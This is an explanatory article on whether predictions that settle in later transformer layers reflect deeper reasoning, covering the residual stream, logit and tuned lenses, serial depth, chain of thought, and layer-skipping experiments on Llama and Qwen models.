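# Does computation in later layers mean deeper reasoning in language models?

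## How a language model computes in layers, and what "deeper" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which send each token through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, and its successor GPT-3 has 96. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

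When a model's answer takes shape only in the last layers, researchers often treat that as a sign of more abstract or more effortful thinking, as if early layers did simple processing and late layers did hard reasoning. Whether this inference is sound depends on what late layers do and on what "deeper" means, because the word covers several properties that can occur separately.

### From tokens to a prediction

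The model first replaces each input token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running state to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention as reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. In a language model, attention can draw only on the current token and those before it. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector separately.

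Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out the arithmetic for the common variant of the design. In a slightly condensed form it reads:

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream entering layer l, a(l) is the layer's attention output and m(l) is its feed-forward output. The attention part computes a(l) from a rescaled copy of h(l). The feed-forward part then computes m(l) from a rescaled copy of h(l) + a(l), so its input includes what attention has just added.

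Nothing in this update overwrites anything. A layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that. Over a stack of L layers, the final state is therefore a plain sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added:

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

Layer 40 receives the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of earlier layers, including layers 3 and 39, and it may respond to any of them. Its position determines which outputs it could build on, but an argument about depth also needs experiments to show which ones it does build on.

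To turn the last state into a prediction, the model multiplies a rescaled copy of h(L) by an output matrix W. This gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities:

p = softmax(Norm(h(L)) · W)

Norm stands for the rescaling. The model then picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

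Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own model, describes a residual stream four times the usual width, with learned matrices that mix its four strands between layers. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses "attention residuals", in which each layer takes a weighted sum of earlier outputs. The plain design gives every earlier output the same weight, as *Depth Memory* (2026) notes. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot found a small but consistent gain in performance for about 2% more computation when the model runs. Both models still run their layers in order, but results from plain-sum models, such as the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues studied, may not apply to them.

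### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. For layer l the formula is

p(l) = softmax(Norm(h(l)) · W)

The only change from the real output step is that h(l) replaces h(L), as if the remaining layers added nothing. The method also assumes that middle layers write in the same coordinates as the final layer, which W decodes. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same function, but the lens would then produce gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real models might not do this. First, each layer adds to its input, so it can very easily learn to leave the vector unchanged. Second, weight decay, a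 training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. How well the assumption holds varies, so researchers developed a learned correction called the tuned lens.

The settling layer is the first layer at which the prediction decoded with such a readout comes within some chosen distance of the final one. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the decoded prediction often came close to the final one long before the last layer.

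### Every token gets every layer

A standard transformer applies all of its layers to every token, as *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) notes. A prediction that settles late therefore takes no more computation than one that settles early. If one prediction in GPT-2 settles at layer 20 and another at layer 45, the model still runs every layer for both.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual estimate that a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The amount of computation is only nominally the same for every token. Attention adds operations that depend on the length of the text, so a token far into a long document may take more computation than one near its start. This extra computation doesn't depend on how hard the next word is to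 predict.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which have several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, in each layer and use only a few of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 49 billion per token, because each layer activates 6 of its 384 experts, plus one that every token shares. The token affects which weights the model uses but not how many, so a predictable comma and the answer to a sum each take roughly 98 billion operations, excluding the attention term.

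Some models are designed to give different tokens different amounts of computation. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) caps the number of tokens that can take part in a given layer's computation and lets the network learn which ones do. In Meituan's LongCat-Flash, some experts simply return their input, so the number of active parameters ranges from 18.6 to 31.3 billion per token depending on context (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*, 2025). The evidence that tokens differ in this way comes from counting the computations that ran for each one, which a token's settling layer doesn't measure.

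### Four meanings of "deeper"

In its plainest sense, "deeper" refers only to a layer's position in the stack. Layer 40 is deeper than layer 10 because it comes later.

A computation can also be deep in the sense that it takes many serial steps, each of which needs the result of an earlier one. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but adding them in pairs, with all the pairs in a round added at once, takes only ten rounds. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure serial depth by representing the network as a circuit of simple operations and finding the longest path from input to output. Of the reasonably sized circuits that could represent the network, they use the one whose longest path is shortest. They prefer this to counting layers because it is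 unclear whether a rescaling step is a layer of its own, or whether attention should count as deeper than a single matrix multiplication. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they put the longest path at no more than 11,662 steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a close variant of the measure and give an approximation for standard transformers:

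serial depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

In this formula, d is the length of the residual vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and each logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. With d = 4,096 and S = 65,536, each layer adds 48 + 16 + 17 = 81 steps. Serial depth rises in proportion to the number of layers, so it is easy to confuse with position. But serial depth is the maximum the architecture allows, and a particular answer may need only a small fraction of those steps.

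The third meaning is abstraction. A representation is more abstract if it stays the same across different surface forms. If "the capital of France" and "la capitale de la France" produce nearly the same vector at some layer, that vector represents the city rather than the wording. Abstraction does not necessarily keep increasing through the last layer, because the final layers have to produce one particular token, in one language and one spelling, which favors less abstract representations.

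Finally, "deeper" can mean more effortful. A standard model does a fixed amount of computation within one forward pass, so more effort can only mean, in a weaker sense, that the answer depended on more of the layers, all of which run anyway. A model shows adaptive depth use if it relies on more layers for harder inputs than for easier ones.

A prompt from nostalgebraist's post shows how much these meanings can differ. The first sentence is "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter." The second breaks off after "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma". Under the logit lens, that word appears only in the very last layers, later than most of the predictions in the post, so the prediction is about as deep as possible if depth means position.

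Yet the task is to copy a word, and two attention steps can do that. The first step marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second finds a token whose mark matches the current word, "say", and copies that token. The second step needs the result of the first, so the computation requires two steps in sequence. Elhage and colleagues found attention units that copy this way, which they call induction heads, in toy models with two layers. The post does not trace how GPT-2 itself did the copying, so the model may have used more steps. The task also doesn't require abstraction, since the same rule would copy a nonsense word. GPT-2 used the same 48 layers for this prediction as for every other token in the passage.

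### Serial steps across tokens

Besides computing layer by layer, a model can compute serially by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information inside the network moves up through the layers, or across to later tokens and up from there. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token.

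Suppose a 48-layer model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer. The longest chain of dependent layers grows from 48 to 101 × 48, or 4,848. The final layer of one pass can affect the first layer of the next only through the token it produces, which carries less than 16 bits in GPT-2's vocabulary, but this happens with every new token. Layer 5 of the last pass is therefore early in the stack but may depend on thousands of earlier steps.

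In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model's depth limits how many serial steps it can compute without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought of T tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which parallel computation handles well. Theorists believe the other three, which include repeated squaring and finding the combined result of a series of permutations, are inherently serial. On these three, models without a chain of thought failed or needed very many layers, while models with one needed only a small number of layers to succeed.

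*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that a chain of thought adds little computational power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input. All these results concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and they do not establish that a trained model uses its written steps or its layers in that way.

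Developers have mostly gained serial steps by having models write more. Sheffield and colleagues find that serial depth per forward pass has grown slowly in open models in recent years. The exceptions are designs that loop over the same layers several times, or that feed an internal vector back to the start in place of a written token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats such "latent thought" as a way to add steps without passing through language. Because a looped model can apply one layer many times in a pass, you can tell even less from a layer's number about how many steps came before it.

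There are three competing views of what the late layers contribute in an ordinary stack of layers. The first is that they do the harder work, because only they can build on everything the earlier layers have computed. The second, which Csordás and colleagues argue for, is that the second half of the network mainly refines the next-token probabilities, using information already present by the middle. The third is that refinement is one job among several, and that early, middle and late layers each do a different kind of work.

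## The case that later layers do the harder work

If a problem takes more serial steps than ten layers can perform, layer 10 cannot hold the answer, whatever the weights. Supporters of the view that later layers do the harder work combine this limit with an observation about trained models. When researchers decode the middle layers, predictable words tend to reach the top of the ranking in earlier layers than unpredictable words do. The deep-thinking ratio, which scores a model's text by the share of tokens that settle in late layers, also relies on the inference that late-settling tokens require harder work.

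### Problems that need more layers

Suppose a traveler has a list of direct flights and wants to know whether any route, with any number of changes, leads from one airport to another. Computer scientists call this problem graph connectivity. Following flights one at a time can take as many steps as there are airports, but a doubling method is much quicker. It starts with single flights, joins them to find every route of up to two flights, joins those routes to find every route of up to four, and so on. With 128 airports, seven rounds cover every possible route.

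Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can carry out this method with two layers per round. The first layer checks, for every three airports i, k and j, whether there are routes from i to k and from k to j. The second records that i reaches j if the check succeeded for any k. For n airports the total is

layers = 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the 18 extra layers prepare the input and read off the answer. For 128 airports this comes to 32 layers, the depth of many models with about 7 billion parameters. The construction has its costs. It needs n³ blank tokens as scratch space, about 2.1 million for 128 airports, and some of its attention looks at later tokens as well as earlier ones, which a language model's attention can't do.

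Doubling also works for tracking a changing state, such as the order of five cups after a series of n moves. Each pair of neighboring moves can be combined into one, so the whole series reduces to a single move in about log₂ n rounds, just as 1,024 numbers can be added in ten rounds. For problems of this kind, known as regular languages, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, so 32 layers are enough for 64 moves.

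If some widely held conjectures are true, a shallow model can't match this just by being wider. As inputs grow, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are solvable by circuits of fixed depth. Graph connectivity and the harder regular languages probably lie outside that class, and extra width doesn't help unless it grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. A long chain of thought can substitute for more layers, but a very short one can't. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) points to a similar limit for networks of parallel computers with little memory each. Every known method for connectivity on such a network takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the input size, and researchers conjecture that no faster method exists.

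*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that transformers with fixed numerical precision form a strict depth hierarchy, in which deeper ones can solve problems that shallower ones can't solve with any choice of weights. The hierarchy also closely predicts how many layers trained transformers need for problems built around sequential dependencies.

Merrill and Sabharwal ran a similar check on the cup problem, using the 60 rearrangements of five objects that mathematicians call A₅. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest series each could follow with at least 95% accuracy, keeping the best run at each depth. The results fit the line

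layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

with an r² of 0.93, so about five extra layers doubled the length a model could handle. By this formula, 12 layers can follow about 55 moves and 24 layers about 310. Width did far less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven moves.

This is good evidence that depth matters for serial problems, but weaker evidence that late layers do harder work than early ones. In the connectivity construction, the same two layers repeat, and each round performs the same operation on longer routes. The late layers hold results that took more steps to reach, but no single layer does harder work than another.

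### What depth allows and what training produces

Training doesn't always find the weights whose existence these theorems establish.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show how wide the gap can be between what a transformer has enough layers to compute and what it learns. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which points in a graph are connected whenever the shortest route between any two connected points has at most 3^L links, so two layers should be enough for routes of up to nine links. They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, where no route is longer than nine links, their accuracy fell to nearly zero, and adding layers didn't fix this.

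The researchers trace the failure to a shortcut. In a random graph, points with many links usually belong to the same connected part, so a model can do well by counting links without following a route. Their analysis of the simplified model shows that training favors this shortcut when too many of the examples exceed what the model's depth can handle. When they removed those examples, ordinary two-layer transformers learned a method that also worked on the chains. The architecture was the same in both cases, so you couldn't tell from the number of layers alone whether a model was following routes or counting links.

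The most recent theory has the same gap. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study a model that explores a graph by writing out each move and backing up at dead ends. A model with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) links before choosing a move, which is two links with three layers and 129 with ten. But their proof that training can produce a working search covers only two-layer models and carefully chosen examples, not the deeper models that look further ahead.

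Some trained models seem to use their layers for planning. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports on GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on artificial school math problems that include irrelevant quantities. Before a model began writing its solution, a simple classifier could identify the quantities needed for the answer from the model's internal state. The written solutions almost never included an unnecessary step. Models with 20 narrow layers did better on these problems than models with 4 wide ones, and the classifier results linked later layers to longer chains of internal steps. This is probably the best evidence for the view from a trained network. However, these were small models trained only on such problems, and most tokens in ordinary text don't require a long chain of deductions.

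### Prediction depth as a measure of difficulty

For ordinary inputs, the case rests on the layer at which a model's prediction stops changing, an idea that came from image recognition. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) found, at each layer of an image classifier, the 30 training images whose internal representations were closest to a new image's. They took the most common label among those 30 as that layer's prediction. An image's prediction depth is the first layer at which this prediction matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer.

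Images with a low prediction depth looked typical of their class, and the networks tended to learn them early in training and classify them correctly. Images with a high prediction depth were often confusing or mislabeled. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to language models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They used 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B, an open model, to find when in training its answer to each test question stopped changing. They compared that point with the layer at which the finished model's top answer stopped changing. The two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks they report, with correlations from 0.156 to 0.660.

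Late settling does go with some kind of difficulty, but the same studies give reasons for caution. In the image networks, some early predictions were confident and wrong. The networks classified birds in flight against a blue sky as airplanes from the first layers on. For one group of 100 difficult images, a vote taken at a middle layer was right 98% of the time and the full network 25%, so the later layers had replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The researchers chose this group partly by how the network handled the images after training on their labels, so nobody could select such images in advance. Training also affected how late the network settled. When Baldock and colleagues used a training goal that didn't reward confident answers, the network separated the classes only in its last layers, although the images were no harder.

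Among the language results, the correlation on a logic test called LogiQA was 0.498, even though Pythia got only 21.4% of the questions right. The measure detects when the model's answer stabilizes, whether or not the model can solve the problem.

### Guess first, refine later

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this kind for language models. The researchers ran GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and decoded every layer with the tuned lens, the corrected version of the logit lens.

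Gupta and colleagues sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, mostly punctuation and words like "the" and "of", make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer but only 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of the first-layer guesses from this group had changed by the final layer, as had nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that early layers have little context to go on, so the best available guess is a common word, which later layers replace as context accumulates.

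They then measured the first layer at which the model's final prediction reached the top rank. For determiners such as "the", the average was around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which have 32 layers each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. At layer 10, the top guess was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark.

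When Pythia-6.9B correctly answered a factual question with three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank near layer 27 on average, the second near layer 20 and the third near layer 12. Single-token answers reached the top rank near layer 15. The researchers suggest that the first token of a longer answer is the hardest because it commits the model to the rest of the answer, while the later tokens are easy to predict once the first is in place.

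The network appeared to process multiple-choice questions in two phases. On MMLU, an exam with options A to D, the four letters rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network. In the second half, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias toward A. On a sentiment test, the options "positive" and "negative" rose in the same way, but "positive" then stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

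To check this without relying on the lens, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. They took the internal state at the answer position from a run on a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where the lens first showed all the valid options in the top ranks. In Llama3-8B, the lens estimate was too late, partly because "neutral", which wasn't an option, was among the top-ranked words.

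The patching is solid evidence that by the middle layers the state at that position fixes which *set* of answers the model will choose from. It is weaker evidence about what the later layers do, because the researchers counted whether the answer was a letter or a sentiment word, not whether it was correct. The result would be the same whether the later layers worked out the answer or copied one that earlier layers had computed at another position. The researchers call the second phase "option-reasoning", but their only evidence for that label is the shifting ranks under the lens.

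### The head start of frequent words

The comparison between function words and content words has a more basic problem. If early layers favor common words by default, "the" will seem to settle early wherever it is the final prediction. Similarly, someone who answers "no" to every question before reading it will be right immediately whenever the answer is "no", but that doesn't show those questions were easy. The model may have done just as much work after "the" first appeared to rule out the alternatives.

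In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens make up at least 75% of first-layer guesses, and about a fifth of those guesses match the final prediction. These matches are about 15% of all predictions. The same ten tokens make up 33% of final predictions, so in nearly half the cases where the model ends up predicting one of them, that token was already its top guess after one layer.

This probably isn't all luck. Ten tokens share that 33%, so a guess that ignored the context would normally match less than one time in five. Even the current word alone gives some information, since "of" is a good guess after "because". But a large part of the gap between layer 5 and layer 20 could come from where the two kinds of word start rather than how much computation they need.

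Gupta and colleagues reply in two ways. In one, they measure the last time a word enters the top ranks instead of the first, and they get similar results. This check accounts for words that reach the top ranks for a layer or two and then drop out, but not for a default guess that happens to be right from the beginning. That word never leaves the top ranks, so its first and last entries fall on the same layer.

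The researchers also addressed the possibility that the lens itself exaggerates frequent words, since a tuned lens learns by imitating the model's final predictions and those words could dominate its training. They trained a new lens in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. They also found that the lens gave each word about the same average probability in early layers as the model did in its final predictions, and concluded that it wasn't exaggerating the frequent ones.

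The second finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tuned lens, as Belrose and colleagues designed it, adds a learned constant to every state it decodes. Even if an early state contained no information about the context, that constant could reproduce the overall frequencies of words, and the averages would match. The retrained lens is better evidence, though it covers only one token. Even if both tests had succeeded completely, they would only have shown that early layers really favor frequent words, which is the premise of the objection.

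The plain logit lens, a different readout, gives some independent support for the ordering. Its early guesses in these models are mostly rare tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the method's failure on early layers, so it doesn't favor frequent words early on. In the master's project *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) applied this lens to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers. Conjunctions still settled first, near layer 22, followed by determiners and prepositions near 25, nouns and verbs near 27, and proper nouns near 28.

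The gap here is about 6 layers instead of 15, and the measure has its own bias. Rathi tracked the rank of the correct next word and counted the word as settled once its rank stayed exactly the same for five layers. Rathi assigned the last layer to words that never met this test. A word ranked around 5,000th will rarely keep exactly the same rank that long. The measure would therefore tend to record content words, which the model more often got wrong, as settling late even if they took no more work than other words.

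A fairer test would compare function words with content words of equal frequency, or include only cases where the default guess was wrong. None of the replies includes such a test.

The three-token facts are harder to explain away, since "City" is not a word that a model would guess by default. Its early arrival after "New York" suggests that fewer layers are enough when the preceding text nearly determines the next token. But when the models recalled a *wrong* fact, the first token of a longer answer no longer needed more layers than a single-token answer, although later tokens still tended to come sooner than the first. Gupta and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. They also cite earlier work that locates stored facts in the middle feed-forward layers. If that is right, "New" may settle late because the fact it depends on enters the residual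 stream late, and not because the layers that follow do difficult work on it.

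## The case that later layers mostly refine the next-word prediction

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of the trained models they tested depend very little on one another, and they conclude that these layers mainly refine the prediction for the current token. If the layers were doing substantial further computation on the output of earlier layers, each should depend heavily on the layers just below it.

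Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer open model from Meta. Many of the results come from only 10 random problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They repeated the main measurements on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and on three Qwen 3 models, and added the OLMo 2 family in the version published at the NeurIPS conference. Ten problems is a small sample, but late layers that build on each other should be easiest to detect in math, because earlier studies had found that removing layers hurts math performance most.

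### The size and direction of each addition

The simplest measurement compares the length of the vector a layer adds with the length of the vector it adds to. Writing c(l) for the layer's whole contribution, a(l) + m(l), the formula is

relative contribution = ‖c(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

where the double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length. Csordás and colleagues also computed the ratio separately for attention, ‖a(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖, and for the feed-forward part, ‖m(l)‖ / ‖h(l) + a(l)‖. In Llama 3.1 70B the whole layer's ratio is fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Attention drops the most. Since attention is the only part that brings in information from other tokens, the model probably gathers most of its context in the first half.

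The size of a layer's change to the residual stream is only a rough guide to its importance, though. When two words have almost equal logits, a 1% change can reverse their order.

The next measurement is the cosine of the angle between a layer's contribution and the residual stream it receives:

cosine = c(l) · h(l) / (‖c(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

Csordás and colleagues measure the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it is added to. They interpret a value near zero as writing a new feature, a negative value as erasing existing features and a positive value as strengthening them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer is near zero, the next few are mostly positive and the rest of the first half is mostly negative. Around the middle, where the contributions shrink, the value abruptly becomes positive and the layers start to strengthen existing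 features.

The researchers point out that a layer can strengthen old features and write new ones in the same step, and that the cosine then misses the new ones. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (1, 3). The cosine is about 0.32, which counts as strengthening, but nine-tenths of the addition's squared length lies in a direction the stream didn't contain. Layers in the second half could therefore have a positive cosine and still do a good deal of new computation.

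### Skipping one layer at a time

Better evidence comes from intervening on the model. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally and recorded every layer's contribution. They then ran the same prompt again while skipping one layer, s, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged. For each layer l above s they computed

change = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

where c′(l) is the contribution of layer l in the run without layer s. A value of zero means that layer l added exactly what it would have added anyway. They also measured how far the output moved, as ‖y − y′‖, where y and y′ are the two lists of next-token probabilities.

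Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had a much larger effect on what later layers added than skipping one in the second half. But when the researchers included the prediction for the current token, late layers had about as large an effect on the output as early ones. The paper's abstract reports that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on "future computations and output predictions". For outputs, that holds only for predictions at *later* tokens.

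Layers that only refine a prediction can still change which word the model ranks first. Suppose that at the middle of the network the correct word is 2 logits behind its only rival, and that each of ten late layers then improves its position by 0.5 logits, without using anything the other nine add. The correct word finishes 3 logits ahead, and its probability rises from 12% to 95%. Without these layers, the model would get the word wrong. Csordás and colleagues also found that deeper models do better across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, after controlling for width. They still consider it wasteful to use late layers this way, since only the few most probable tokens matter in practical use.

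For each pair of layers, the researchers reported the largest change at any token in any prompt, in case some late layers matter only rarely. This makes the finding of weak dependence more convincing, because no token in the sample showed a strong effect. It also makes the finding about outputs less precise, because one badly disrupted prediction is enough to give a layer a high score. Two layers with the same score could therefore differ a lot in how often they matter.

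*Leveraging the True Depth of LLMs* (2026) provides independent evidence that layers depend weakly on their neighbors. The study ran pairs of consecutive layers in Llama 2 7B in parallel, so the second layer of each pair did not receive the first layer's output. Average accuracy fell by only 1.5%, with no retraining.

The skipping results weaken the argument from serial steps, the best theoretical reason to think that late layers do harder work. An 80-layer model can run 80 steps in sequence, each depending on the one before. But if the upper 40 layers all work mainly from the output of layer 40, the longest chain the model uses is closer to 41 steps.

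Not every model fits this description. In the Qwen 3 models, the contributions of late layers shrink less than in Llama, and Qwen 3 32B seems to use all its layers. Until around layer 40, it accumulates information at each token separately, hardly building on what it computed at previous tokens. It then starts to combine this information, mostly in a single layer. Its late layers still have reduced effects on later tokens, but the shift between early and late layers does not happen at the same depth in every model.

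### Effects on later tokens

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the model reuses the results of late layers. They skipped a layer at one token and all the tokens before it, then measured changes only at the tokens after it. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The instruction-tuned version, which Meta trained further to follow requests, showed the same contrast between the two halves, although all its layers mattered somewhat more. The researchers infer that late layers aren't computing reusable intermediate results.

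Part of this weakness follows from the architecture. A layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it or through the token the model emits. With layers numbered from 0 to 79, layer 10 has 69 layers above it that could use its output, layer 70 has nine, and the last layer has none. The experiment also rules out effects through the emitted token, because the text is the same in both runs. In ordinary use, though, a late layer that changes a written "17" to "18" mid-calculation may change everything the model writes afterward.

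The objection explains a gradual decline better than a sudden one. The number of layers that can read a layer's output falls by only one from each layer to the next, such as from 40 to 39 at the middle of the network. Changes can also grow as they pass through more layers, which gives early layers more influence but doesn't explain a sudden drop at the middle. Some layers near the top also affect later tokens, even though very few layers can read their output. The sharp drop is therefore probably something the model learned.

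Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, found evidence of the same pattern with a harsher intervention. In one version, they replaced the internal states of previous tokens at a chosen layer with random vectors. Across four models and four tasks, this often did little or no harm when the layer was in the top part of the network. The remaining layers could still attend to those tokens, but the model's output evidently depended little on them by then.

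Together these results show that models take in most of the information from other tokens in early layers. They show less about how complex the late layers' computation is for the *current* token. If a model finished a difficult calculation in layer 70 and used the result only to choose the next word, layer 70 would score close to zero on the test of future effects, so that test can't rule out such calculations. The evidence against them is the earlier result that late layers hardly depend on one another.

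### Convergence under the logit lens

Csordás and colleagues also decoded each layer with the logit lens and compared the result with the final prediction. One comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In its usual form it is

KL = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the final probability of token v, q(v) is the probability decoded from the middle layer, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The other comparison counted how many of the five most probable tokens the two predictions had in common.

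Both measures begin to converge on the final prediction around the middle of the network, near where the cosine changes sign and effects on later tokens fade. The researchers say this confirms that the second half refines the output.

The timings agree closely, but we can't tell from convergence alone whether the later layers refine a prediction or do harder work. If the final top five predictions start to emerge only after the middle layers, either the middle state already contained them in a form that the output matrix can't decode, or the later layers computed them. The lens would show a rising curve in both cases.

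### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

A separate experiment asked what a deeper model does with its additional layers. It might use them for computations that a shallower model has no room for, or it might divide the same computation into smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers they trained a linear map f to predict the larger model's residual stream at layer l from the smaller model's at layer k. They scored each map by its relative error:

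error = ‖h₁₄(l) − f(h₁.₅(k))‖ / ‖h₁₄(l)‖

Here h₁₄ and h₁.₅ are the residual streams of the 14B and 1.5B models. The best matches were between layers at the same *relative* depth, so the middle of the 1.5B model, around layer 14, corresponds to the middle of the 14B model, around layer 24. The larger model therefore looks like a stretched-out version of the smaller one. If it had done something new in its last 20 layers, those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

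This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. Some of the pattern would appear in almost any pair. Both residual streams start as a representation of the current token and end as a prediction of the next, so the two models' first layers should match each other, as should their last layers. A low error means only that the map predicts most of the vector's length. A computation found only in the larger model could be in the small part that the map gets wrong.

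Layers may also share the same work by averaging out their errors rather than by each taking a smaller step. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls in inverse proportion to depth. It suggests this is probably because many layers do similar jobs and their errors partly cancel, as when several people estimate the same distance and take the average. On this account, layer 60 makes another attempt at much the same correction as layer 59. Both accounts imply that additional layers mostly don't build on each other's results, but averaging fits the skipping experiments better because averaged estimates needn't depend on one another.

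### Why late layers might change so little

The most common explanation is where transformers rescale their vectors. The usual design, called pre-layer normalization, rescales only the copy of the residual stream that each attention or feed-forward part takes as input, so the stream itself keeps growing from layer to layer. At the start of training, each part therefore adds a vector of about the same length to an increasingly long one.

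*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. Suppose n layers each add a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. The squared lengths add up, so the expected squared length of the stream is n and its length is about √n. The next layer's relative contribution is then

1 / √n

which is one-half after four layers and one-eighth after 64. To overwrite the stream, a layer would need an output of length √n. Training can enlarge late outputs, and the study finds that they do grow, but as Csordás and colleagues note, weight decay works against this.

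The derivation predicts that the ratio declines smoothly, from 0.18 at the 30th layer to 0.14 at the 50th, whereas in Llama 3.1 70B it drops sharply. The growth of the residual stream puts late layers at a disadvantage from the start of training, but something in training must produce the abrupt change in the middle of the model.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, develop the explanation further. They consider how a layer's output y responds to a small change in its input x:

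∂y/∂x = I + J

I is the identity matrix, which passes the change along unchanged, and J is the response of the layer's own computation. Because the layer first divides its input by the input's scale, J shrinks as the stream grows. In a very deep network, the late layers would approach identity maps, which copy their input. The researchers' plots of this derivative for Llama 2 7B show late layers moving toward the identity.

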